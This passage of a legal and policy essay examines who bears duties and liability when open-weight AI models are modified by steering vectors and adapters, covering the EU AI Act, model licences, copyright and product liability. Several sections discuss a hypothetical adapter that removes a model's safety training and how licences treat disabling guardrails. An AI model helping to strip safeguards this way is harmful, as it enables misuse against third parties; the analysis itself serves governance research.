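There are good practical reasons to place duties on the original developer. A regulator can supervise 15 companies much more easily than the often anonymous makers of hundreds of thousands of adapters. The original developer also knows the most about the model, has the money to test it, and is the only party that can withhold the weights. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream modifiers may lack the information to assess their own changes. They recommend requiring original developers to reduce the risks from modification, and would regulate modifiers directly only where modifications could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

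The same concentration of responsibility can make developers too cautious. If a company has to answer for what strangers do with its model but gains little from their useful add-ons, it may keep the weights closed or make the model hard to modify for any purpose. Either choice would prevent files A and B along with D. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* tests whether a protected model can still learn harmless tasks. That test would be a sensible requirement for any tamper-resistant release.

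File D is the easiest case for this approach. The developer knows that someone will probably make such a file, and can measure what the model does without its refusals. If the risk is acceptable even then, D adds no large-scale danger the developer has not already considered. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should not publish the weights. D's maker has no duties in either case. But the assessment covers only systemic risks, so a model could pass even though D would make it more useful for harassment or small-scale fraud.

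File C is just as foreseeable in general, since tens of thousands of similar adapters exist. The developer cannot know whose face the next one will depict, and leaving that person out of the training data would not help, because the adapter supplies the likeness. The Code of Practice includes non-consensual intimate images among the risks developers should draw on for their initial list. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and C needs only an ordinary image model, so the assessment would probably leave out the harm to the person in the pictures.

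### An unexpected add-on a year after release

Suppose a year after release, someone publishes an adapter that makes the model far more capable in dangerous areas of biology than the worst-case tests suggested. The developer has not necessarily broken the Code. The Code requires tests that are at least state of the art, and those tests could not have included a method that nobody knew at the time. Whether the developer is liable to anyone the adapter harms is a separate question.

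Once the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its original justification for the release no longer holds, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update its report to the AI Office "within a reasonable amount of time". That report should already list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. The developer must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, but publishing an adapter is not in itself a serious incident.

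If the developer finds that the risk has become unacceptable, the Code tells it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A developer can switch off a closed model, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute suggests stopping further downloads, which can slow the spread, and offering a safer replacement. The replacement will appeal to most users, but those who want the dangerous adapter have a strong reason to keep the old version.

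Under the Code of Practice, monitoring lasts only until the developer stops making the model available. A developer that takes down the weights because of one dangerous add-on could therefore stop monitoring for others, even while people continue to use and modify the copies they have.

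## Whether a model's licence binds the maker of an add-on

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, but it can attach a licence. The licence will usually bind someone who makes an add-on, because most makers have to run the model to produce one. It does so as a contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Copyright would also bind people who had not agreed, but most steering vectors and adapters probably copy nothing that copyright protects. Many leading open-weight models now have such permissive licences that the developer would have little to enforce under contract or copyright.

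### Contract and copyright

If the maker of file D promised the base model's developer not to remove the model's safeguards and then breaks that promise, the developer can sue for breach or end the maker's licence. A stranger who downloads D makes no promise by doing so, although they probably made one when they obtained the base model. A copyright owner can stop anyone from copying or adapting the work without permission, even someone who made no promise. A licence is one way to give that permission.

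"Derivative" can mean different things in copyright law and contract law. In US copyright law, a derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film of a novel, and it infringes only if it takes protected material from the original. In a contract, the parties can define the word as they like and attach duties to a file that copies nothing from the original.

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), people accept the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. Black Forest Labs' image model *FLUX.2 dev* has a Hugging Face page where visitors must click "Agree" and share their contact details before they can download it. A click gives the developer better evidence of agreement than use alone. US courts readily enforce terms that people saw and accepted, but are more cautious when someone only used a product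 whose terms were elsewhere. A person who got the weights from an unofficial copy could argue that they never agreed to the terms.

Some makers of add-ons never handle the base model. In *About LORA license*, a question posted on Hugging Face, Andrewzhu100 describes training an adapter for a FLUX model through an online service and then releasing it under a permissive licence. The maker would have agreed to the service's terms, but not necessarily to the model's. Someone can also make a new adapter by subtracting one public adapter from another, which doesn't require a copy of the base model.

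Breaking a licence term does not always infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court ruled on a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. It held that players who used the program broke the game's ban on such programs but did not infringe copyright, because the ban did not concern copying, adapting or any other right reserved to the copyright owner. A ban on removing a model's safeguards is closer to those rights because it restricts changes to the work, but the copyright owner would still need to show that loading an add-on creates an adaptation of the model.

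### How current licences define derivatives

Meta's Llama 4 licence does not mention adapters or define "derivative works", so a court would probably start from that term's meaning in copyright law. Meta also has a naming rule that does not use the term. Anyone who uses Llama to create, train or improve an AI model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". An adapter might count as an AI model under this rule, but the 8,192 numbers in file A probably would not.

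Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models before Gemma 4, define "Model Derivatives" as modifications to Gemma, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring "patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output" from Gemma. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the 2022 licence for the image model Stable Diffusion, has a similar clause that lists "activations" instead of "operations".

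Those words seem to describe a steering vector, but both clauses also require the patterns to go into another model so that it performs similarly to the original. File A is not a model, and its purpose is to make the base model behave differently. The drafters evidently had in mind distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. Google and the OpenRAIL drafters could argue more strongly that file A is a "modification" or a work "based on" the model, though neither text makes clear whether these terms include a separate file that changes the model only while someone is using it.

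Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion, names "low-rank adaptation" models in its Community License, so the licence's definition clearly includes ordinary adapters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* covers any "customized or fine-tuned version" of the model. An adapter's maker could argue that the adapter is only part of a customised version. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms*, which govern one company's paid service for using the model, avoid this argument by including "auxiliary models that are trained for compatibility with" it. That wording covers adapters, but arguably not steering vectors made without training.

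NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025 covers all modifications and works based on the model. Its replacement, the Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026), follows Apache 2.0, a common software licence, and excludes works that "remain separable from" the original. An adapter that a user can unload in seconds fits this exclusion well, but a model with the adapter merged into it does not.

The table compares the licences. "Safeguards" refers to what happens if a licensee deliberately weakens them.

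| Licence | Are adapters named? | Could it cover a steering vector? | What must distributors pass on? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | No | Doubtful; "derivative works" is undefined | A copy of the licence | Breach; Meta may end the licence |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 (Google) | No | Possibly, as a modification or work based on the model | The licence and its use limits, as enforceable terms | Google may end the licence if this breaches its use policy |
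| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | No | Possibly, for the same reason | The licence and its use limits, as enforceable terms | No specific ban |
| Stability AI Community License | Yes | Possibly, as a modification | A copy of the licence | Stability AI may end the licence if this breaches its use policy |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (Black Forest Labs) | No, but it names fine-tuned versions | Possibly, as a work based on the model | The licence, including its ban on commercial use | Breach; the licence ends automatically |
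| NVIDIA, October 2025 (NVIDIA) | No | Possibly, as a modification or work based on the model | A copy of the licence with the model itself | The licence ends automatically unless the user adds a similar safeguard |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 (NVIDIA), and Apache 2.0 | No | Probably not, if it stays separable | The licence and notices, with the model or derivatives | No effect |
| MIT | No | The licence does not define derivatives | The licence and copyright notice, with copies of the model | No effect |

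### Safeguards and the end of a licence

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans actions that intentionally remove safety measures, and actions that "facilitate" this. The ban on facilitating fits file D, because its maker helps other people remove the safeguards from their own copies, and it applies whether or not D is a derivative. It could also cover the maker of file F, even though F is only text and code, if that person had accepted the licence.

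Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bars people from using Gemma or its derivatives, or letting others use them, to perform or facilitate dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. Publishing D could count as facilitating such activities. Google also reserves the right to restrict prohibited use "remotely or otherwise", but it can't remotely control a model on someone's own computer.

Under NVIDIA's October 2025 licence, anyone who disables a guardrail or makes it less effective automatically loses their rights, unless they provide a "substantially similar" guardrail suited to their use. A hospital could therefore replace a general refusal to discuss drug doses with a check that the user is a doctor. D's maker provides no replacement. Refusals learned in training probably count as a guardrail, because the definition includes any "technical limitation", though D's maker might argue that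 they are just the model's behaviour and not a guardrail "contained in the Model".

The licences also differ in what people must do when they end. When Meta ends a licence, the person must delete the Llama materials and stop using them, but the licence does not require them to delete their own derivative works, which it says they own. Google and Black Forest Labs require people to stop using and distributing derivatives too, so their licences would be more useful against D if D counts as a derivative.

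Black Forest Labs relies partly on filters outside the model. According to its *FLUX.2 dev*, users must run filters or review content manually, and the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they do. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* extend a similar duty to permitted derivatives. This could help against file C, since a filter can block a sexual image of a real person whichever adapter produced it. The FLUX.1 licence forbids uses that violate other people's rights, but it gives no rights to third parties, so the person in the pictures cannot enforce it.

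### Whether an add-on copies protected material

To succeed in a copyright claim against the maker of an add-on, a developer would need to establish three things:

1. Copyright protects the weights of the base model.
2. The add-on copies or incorporates some of what is protected.
3. Neither the licence nor an exception, such as fair use in the United States, permits this.

Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, and no court appears to have decided it. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, says a file of weights is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works. Two rules of US law support him. Copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose a model's design, training data and settings, software calculates the weights. The Supreme Court also held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that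 effort without creativity is not enough for copyright, so the cost of training a model does not count.

A developer could reply that those human choices shape the result, and that US law protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions that bring about a result in a computer. Meta acted as if copyright applies when it sent GitHub a copyright complaint in March 2023 about a tool for downloading leaked weights of its first LLaMA model. The EU's separate database right probably doesn't help the developer, because it protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data. Trade-secret law doesn't help either once the developer has published the weights.

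The second point is difficult even if the first is correct. In standard LoRA training, matrix A starts as random numbers and B as zeros. The model's original weights, W, influence how both change, because training measures the error of the whole model, but the adapter file contains no copy of W's entries. Some adapter files, however, include whole retrained layers, and a method called PiSSA starts A and B from the largest components of W, which gives the adapter a much closer connection to the original weights.

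A steering vector is further removed from the base model. File A is only a measurement of how the base model responds to formal and casual texts, so it depends on the texts as much as on the model. Copyright does not protect facts, and a developer would have trouble explaining which part of its creative work those 8,192 numbers reproduce. File E is the only one of the six files that plainly copies the weights.

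(File C also raises a different issue, the rights in the pictures that its maker used for training. Claims over characters in such pictures belong with the duties of hosts.)

### The weight differences of 2023

Researchers faced a similar problem in 2023, when Meta licensed its first LLaMA models only for non-commercial research. A group at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 examples. Another group, LMSYS, made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Both groups published the differences between their models' weights and LLaMA's, and LMSYS said it did this to comply with Meta's licence.

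If W is an original weight matrix and W′ the fine-tuned one, the published difference is:

Δ = W′ − W

A user who already has the original weights W adds the difference Δ to get the fine-tuned weights W′. The file containing Δ is useless without W. It is as large as the model, about 26 GB for Vicuna at two bytes per parameter, because these were full fine-tunes. An adapter's BA is added to W in the same way, but its file is far smaller.

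These releases show what careful researchers thought would be acceptable, but no court ruled on them, so they don't establish what the law requires. The Stanford group also limited its weight difference to non-commercial use, so it did not treat the file as unrestricted. If a full weight difference copies nothing protected, an ordinary adapter should not either, since its maker does not start from a fine-tuned copy of W. But a court that objected to a complete set of 13 billion differences, each calculated directly from an original weight, could still accept a small adapter whose values come from training.

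### Game add-ons in US courts

Two American cases about video games are the closest precedents, and they had opposite results. *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, a device that fitted between a game cartridge and the console. It intercepted and replaced values sent to the console, which could give a player more lives or faster movement. It did not alter the cartridge, and its effects ended when the player switched it off. The appeals court held that the Game Genie did not create a derivative work, because it did not incorporate the game in any "concrete or permanent form".

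A steering vector also changes values as they pass through the model, and neither it nor an unmerged adapter alters the stored weights. Under *Galoob*, a person who ran the base model with file A would probably not create a derivative work, so A's maker could not be liable for helping to create one.

In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the same court ruled against the seller of an add-on. Micro Star had collected 300 levels that players had made for the game Duke Nukem 3D and sold them on a disc. The files contained none of the game's pictures, only lists specifying which pictures to put where. The court still found that the levels were probably infringing, because the files described the resulting scenes in exact detail and those scenes were in effect sequels to the game owner's story.

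Like Micro Star's files, D is a separate file that produces its effect with material from the original. The court noted that Micro Star's files worked only with Duke Nukem 3D, and D likewise needs a particular base model or its close relatives. But D does not describe any particular text in detail, since the model's answers depend on what the user asks. A language model also has no story or hero for an add-on to continue. *Galoob* is therefore the better comparison for most add-ons.

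Neither case settles the question for model add-ons. Both involved games, and copyright clearly protects a game's pictures and sounds, but it is uncertain whether it protects model weights. Game Genie users had also bought their cartridges, whereas people who download a model get it under a licence with conditions. Both decisions came from one regional US appeals court, and courts elsewhere need not follow them.

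### Permissive licences and OpenMDW

Whether the licence binds the maker of an add-on matters little for many recent models, because they are released under Apache 2.0 or MIT, software licences that let people use, change and share a model for any purpose. Apache requires those who distribute the model or a derivative to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. Neither licence mentions safeguards, so removing them does not breach either one.

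Several developers have moved to permissive licences. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 (noze, *Gemma 4 moves to Apache 2.0*), and Meta did the same with a 30-billion-parameter model in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The chief executive of the industry group OpenUK called Meta's new terms "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Some of Alibaba's Qwen models also use Apache 2.0, while Kimi K2 has a modified MIT licence with extra requirements for very large commercial deployments (Legal 500, *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI*, 2026). Z.AI's GLM-5.3 Flash is listed under the MIT licence in NVIDIA's model catalogue (NVIDIA, *GLM-5.3 Flash*).

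The change is far from complete. TechTarget reports that 40 of the 68 models in a May 2026 survey by the analyst Stephen O'Grady were not closed. Of those, 20 counted as "open weights" and 20 only as "weights available", a label for models that may carry more restrictions. Older models also keep their old terms, so an adapter for Llama 4 still comes under the Llama 4 licence even though Meta's newest open-weight model uses the Apache licence.

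Commercial customers are one reason for the change. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, treats the licence as the first legal issue to check before using an open-weight model. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom licences often contain elaborate use restrictions that are hard to interpret. A clause aimed at the maker of D therefore also creates legal work for every well-behaved user.

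In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, and NVIDIA said it would use the licence for future releases in four model families. NVIDIA had thus moved from a licence with a guardrail clause to two licences without one in about seven months. By August NVIDIA had put 19 models under OpenMDW 1.1, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a submission asking the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence.

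OpenMDW grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so users don't need to know which of these protects the weights. It does not define a derivative or limit use, but anyone who distributes "any portion" of the materials must keep the licence and the relevant notices. A file that contains no portion of the model, such as file A or an ordinary adapter, would carry no conditions. This is clearer than most older licences, but the developer gives up any contractual claim against D and E, except over missing notices in E.

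One clause in OpenMDW could affect makers of add-ons. Anyone who sues another person or company, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, loses their rights under the licence unless the other side sued first. An illustrator who makes adapters for an image model and then finds her own drawings in its training data would have to choose between suing and keeping the licence. Fontana expects some people in the open-source community to think that including copyright goes too far. Chestek, a lawyer, objects in *For Approval*, a reply to Dolan's submission, that a licensor could end the licence at will and leave users without their business. The Open Source Initiative was still reviewing OpenMDW in August 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*.

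### Which restrictions cost a model the AI Act's exemption

The EU AI Act gives developers another reason to avoid licence restrictions. Providers that release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duties to write documentation and appoint an EU representative, but they must still meet the duties on copyright and training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

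The European Commission considers that a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Four kinds of restriction disqualify a licence: limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, thresholds based on the number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and must not charge for access.

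The FLUX.1 licence does not qualify because it forbids commercial use. The Llama 4 licence does not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release need separate permission. It also denies people and companies based in the EU any rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and the Commission does not accept unfair discrimination by country of origin. MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW should qualify.

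A ban on weakening safeguards is harder to classify. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas where it would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would fit that description. But the Commission also expects anyone to be able to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". NVIDIA's old guardrail clause restricts how people alter the model, whatever they use it for, so it may fall outside the exception for safety terms. If so, a developer could lose the exemption because of the same clause that would apply to D. The Commission should clarify this when it next revises its guidelines. Losing the exemption would be a modest burden, since it only spares developers some paperwork and the need to appoint a representative, and developers of the most capable models cannot use it anyway.

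### Two licences applied to four files

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter test model had released it under either the Llama 4 terms or Apache 2.0, and each add-on maker had accepted the licence when downloading the model.

| File | Llama 4 terms | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A: steering vector for tone | The maker must follow the use policy. A need not carry the licence unless it is a derivative work, which is doubtful | No duties; A stays separable from the model |
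| B: adapter for a firm's contracts | The firm must follow the use policy, but has no duties about notices or names while it keeps B to itself | No duties while B stays inside the firm |
| D: adapter that weakens safety training | The maker breaks the use policy, whether or not D is a derivative. Meta may end the licence | No breach; probably not even a duty to include the licence |
| E: D merged into a full model | The same breach as D. E must also carry the licence, a notice and "Built with Llama", and its name must begin with "Llama" | The maker may publish E with the licence and existing notices, and must mark the changed files |

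Meta's policy also forbids the unlicensed practice of a profession, including law, and one use of file B could break this rule. A law firm can use B to draft contracts without breaking it, but a consultancy without lawyers that sells the same service might break both the licence and the local rules on legal practice.

Under the Llama 4 terms, Meta has its strongest case against the maker of E, because E contains the weights and its maker has broken the use policy. Meta could claim breach of contract and, if copyright protects weights, infringement. It would probably have only the contract claim against the maker of D. It would need to find that maker, who may be anonymous, prove that they accepted the licence, and show a loss, which is difficult because Meta gives the model away. Strangers who load D also break the licence if they accepted it for their own copy of the base model, but Meta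 is unlikely to notice because they do so on their own computers.

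## Who is liable when a modified model causes harm

A licence lets a developer sue people who break its terms, but it gives no right to sue to a stranger whom the modified model injures. That person needs a claim for compensation, which is separate from the regulatory duties in laws such as the AI Act. A regulator can fine a provider for missing documents when nobody was harmed, and an injured person can win compensation from a company that had no regulatory duties. In both Europe and the United States, the easiest party to sue will usually be the business that loaded the add-on and used the modified model. Hobbyists who publish add-ons are mostly outside the EU's new product liability rules, though a court could still find them negligent.

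An injured person can bring two main kinds of claim. In a product liability claim, they must show that a product had a defect, meaning roughly that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. They do not have to show that anyone was careless. The manufacturer, which includes whoever developed the product or put their name on it, must pay, and sometimes so must the maker of a component, an item built into the product or connected to it. In a fault claim, called negligence in English-speaking countries, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Both kinds require causation, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without the defect or the carelessness.

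### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Products supplied before that date stay under the old law, which does not mention software. The new directive expressly lists software as a product. Its recitals give AI systems as an example and treat the companies that provide them as manufacturers.

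Under the Directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. A customer who loses money because a contract drafted with file B lacks a clause cannot claim under the Directive. The person whose face file C reproduces could claim only for a medically recognised psychological injury, and would have to argue that the file is defective even though it works exactly as intended.

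It is also unclear whether an add-on is a product. The recitals exclude information and bare source code, so file F is probably not a product. An adapter changes what a program does when it runs, which makes it more like software than like an e-book. A court could classify file A as either software or data.

An add-on can be a component without being a product. This matters when someone adds it outside the control of the main product's manufacturer, because the injured person can then claim against the add-on's maker only if the add-on is itself a product. Developers of open-weight models rarely control add-ons in this sense. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

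The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading a file to an open repository is not commercial in itself, so a hobbyist who shares a file under an open licence and earns nothing from it should be exempt. If a company builds that file into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the file's defects.

Software can fall outside the exemption even if the supplier charges nothing. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Black Forest Labs asks for contact details before people can download FLUX.2, so it would find the exemption hard to claim. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is probably acting commercially too.

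Manufacturers also cannot limit their liability under the Directive by contract, so the disclaimers in most open licences are no defence. Claimants normally have to prove the defect and the causal link, but a court must presume either one if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut this presumption. Claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works.

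### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into commercial use, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A company that sold file E could count as a manufacturer under this rule. The maker of file D, who supplies only the add-on, probably does not. A business that loads D and runs the model for its work could also count, because a first commercial use is enough.

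Courts look first to product safety law to decide whether a modification is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial under the Directive when it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

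Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is the relevant safety law, because it is more specific to AI than the EU's general rules on consumer products. They propose that a company should count as a new manufacturer under the Directive exactly when it counts as a new provider under the AI Act. Companies would then face a single concept of substantial modification, whether the AI is part of a consumer product or stands alone.

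The match works well with Hacker and Holweg's test, which considers the consequences of a change as well as its compute. It works badly with the European Commission's one-third compute threshold, because the amount of compute used to modify a model has little to do with who should pay for an injury. The adapter in file E falls far below that threshold, so a company that sold E could deny being its manufacturer, even though it had removed the model's safety training.

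A court could avoid this result because the threshold comes from non-binding guidelines on providers' duties for general-purpose models. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to an initial conformity assessment, which only high-risk systems need. For other systems the Act arguably sets no threshold, so the Directive's test of new or increased hazards would apply. A court could also hold that every new provider is a manufacturer but that some manufacturers are not providers.

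The Directive's test is also awkward because a change that the original manufacturer foresaw is not substantial. A careful developer that predicted file D, as the Code of Practice expects, might protect a company that used D from becoming a manufacturer. The recitals omit this condition and treat any change in a product's risk profile as substantial, but a recital cannot override an article. It would be sensible to read "foreseen" as covering changes that the manufacturer assessed and accepted, not every abuse it expected.

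A modifier who becomes a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. For example, a garage that replaced a car's brakes could show that the defect was in the airbag. An adapter's maker will find this harder to prove, because an adapter with matrices in every layer can influence every answer the model gives.

### National law in Europe

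The Directive gives people rights against private companies only once national law implements it, and many countries will miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for doing so. By about September, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had implemented it and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition*. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany, one of the twelve, published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists 13 countries without significant progress, including France and Spain. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government expected to meet the deadline.

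Some national versions favour claimants more than others. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their descriptions of the difficulties that trigger a presumption. German courts will be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers, to produce evidence, so an add-on's maker may have to hand over records even if nobody has sued them.

The Directive does not apply in the UK, except in Northern Ireland. The UK's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), its final report is not expected before late 2027.

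People harmed in ways the Directive doesn't cover mostly rely on national fault law. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's duties as a guide to reasonable care. They also point to a 2013 German judgment that Google had to act once it knew its automatic search suggestions were defamatory. By the same reasoning, someone who learns that their adapter makes a model give dangerous advice and leaves it online is in a weaker legal position than someone who never knew.

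Discrimination law can be stricter because it often doesn't require fault. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses car insurance applicants. They think the original developer should share liability for a substantially modified model only if the original model discriminates in much the same way.

Proving fault in a chain of several companies can be too difficult for one person. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with this but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, a year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, which centre-right members opposed. Italy has acted alone, and since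 30 September 2026 people harmed by an AI system there can obtain evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on liability for AI, so courts apply ordinary state rules on negligence and defective products. No American court appears to have ruled on liability for a steering vector or an adapter, and European courts cannot yet have applied the new Directive to one.

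Under a widely used American rule, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. The developer of a base model will argue that an add-on is such a change. Two New York cases about factory and shop equipment suggest the limits of this argument. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for the altered design. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed its guard. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the dangers of foreseeable modifications.

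Loading file D is similar to removing a guard, so under *Robinson* the base model's developer would have a good defence against a claim about its design. A duty to warn would do little about D, because its users want the safeguards gone, but a warning could help a business that might accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data. Other courts are stricter about design. Hacker and Holweg quote a 1995 Ohio decision, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, under which failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect.

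Under a rule that many states follow, component makers are liable only if the component itself is defective, or if they took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A contractor who trains an adapter and helps install it might have taken such a part, but a stranger who just uploads file A has not.

The closest AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over her son's suicide after he used the Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no final ruling on either point.

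Some proposals and laws explicitly address people who modify AI systems. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI, under which a deployer that substantially modified an AI system could be liable as its developer. The bill does not appear to have passed and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Colorado's AI Act, in the form the legislature passed in 2024, counts anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer. However, it concerns discrimination and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Lawmakers have since postponed the act and worked on replacing it.

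California's AB 316 does not go as far, but it has been in force since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Williams and colleagues discuss clarifying tort law as an alternative to directly regulating those who modify models, but warn that this may not reduce the risks enough.

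### One injury and four possible defendants

Suppose a firm rents out gas heaters in an EU country that has adopted the Directive. In this version of the example, a software contractor trained file B on the firm's old contracts. The firm uses B with the 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to draft rental agreements that include safety instructions. In January 2027 it adds file A, a hobbyist's free steering vector, to make the agreements friendlier. One agreement omits the warning against using the heater indoors. Nobody at the firm reads it before sending it, and a customer suffers carbon monoxide poisoning.

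All four parties could argue that a missing sentence is not a product defect. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that inaccurate health advice did not make a printed newspaper defective. The customer could reply that the defect is in the software that wrote the agreement, or that the heater itself was defective because a product's instructions count towards its safety.

The firm has the weakest legal position. It chose the combination, set the vector's strength and sent the agreement without reading it, so the customer has a strong negligence claim. If the modification was substantial, the firm is also the manufacturer of the modified system. Proof of careful testing would then not be enough, and the firm would have to show that the system was not defective or that another exemption applied. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web software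 Drupal, supports this allocation on the grounds that whoever builds a model into a product decides whether a person must approve its actions.

The contractor sold B, so the exclusion for free software does not apply. As a component maker, the contractor would try to show that B keeps the warning when used as agreed, or that the fault came from the firm's design or instructions. If the contractor is a small business, the firm may have agreed by contract not to recover money from it, but that would not stop the customer from suing the contractor.

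The hobbyist is probably exempt from the Directive. Evidence that A came with clear limits on its strength, and that the firm exceeded them, would help the hobbyist defend a negligence claim. The customer may have little reason to sue the hobbyist, who may be anonymous and unable to pay.

The original developer would want to show that its model, without add-ons, includes the warning when it drafts the same agreement. The Directive also takes account of the foreseeable effects of other products used with a product, so the developer cannot assume that others are responsible for every add-on. If several parties are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them, and that party can then seek contributions from the others.

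### Rerunning the model without each add-on

Hacker and Holweg would also use their comparison between the original and modified models to divide liability. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, they would attribute the harm to the modification and hold the modifier liable. If the original does produce it, its developer would be liable. The developer and modifier may be liable together if both the original model and the modification contribute to the harm.

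With two add-ons, this requires testing four versions of the model. The table uses invented figures to show how many of 1,000 test agreements might omit the warning in two situations.

| Version tested | Add-ons cause the fault only together | Either add-on causes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2 | 2 |
| Base model with A | 3 | 85 |
| Base model with B | 4 | 90 |
| Base model with A and B | 90 | 92 |

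In both situations the comparison favours the original developer, but it does not distinguish between A and B. When the add-ons cause the fault only together, each maker can show that their file works almost perfectly by itself. But removing either file from the combination almost eliminates the fault, so both files are causes.

A simple formula measures the interaction, where r is the number of omissions for each version:

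interaction = r(A and B) − r(A) − r(B) + r(base)

The result would be zero if the two files' effects simply added up. Here it is 90 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 85, so nearly all the omissions come from the combination. But causing harm is not enough to make someone liable. The files may not be defective, and their makers may not have been careless, since neither knew about the other. Only the firm could have tested the two files together, which is a good reason for it to pay.

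When either add-on can cause the fault on its own, the interaction is negative (92 − 85 − 90 + 2 = −81). Removing only one add-on barely helps, so each maker can argue that the harm would have happened anyway. American courts have long rejected this argument when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge before reaching it. They treat both fires as causes, and could treat two faulty add-ons the same way.

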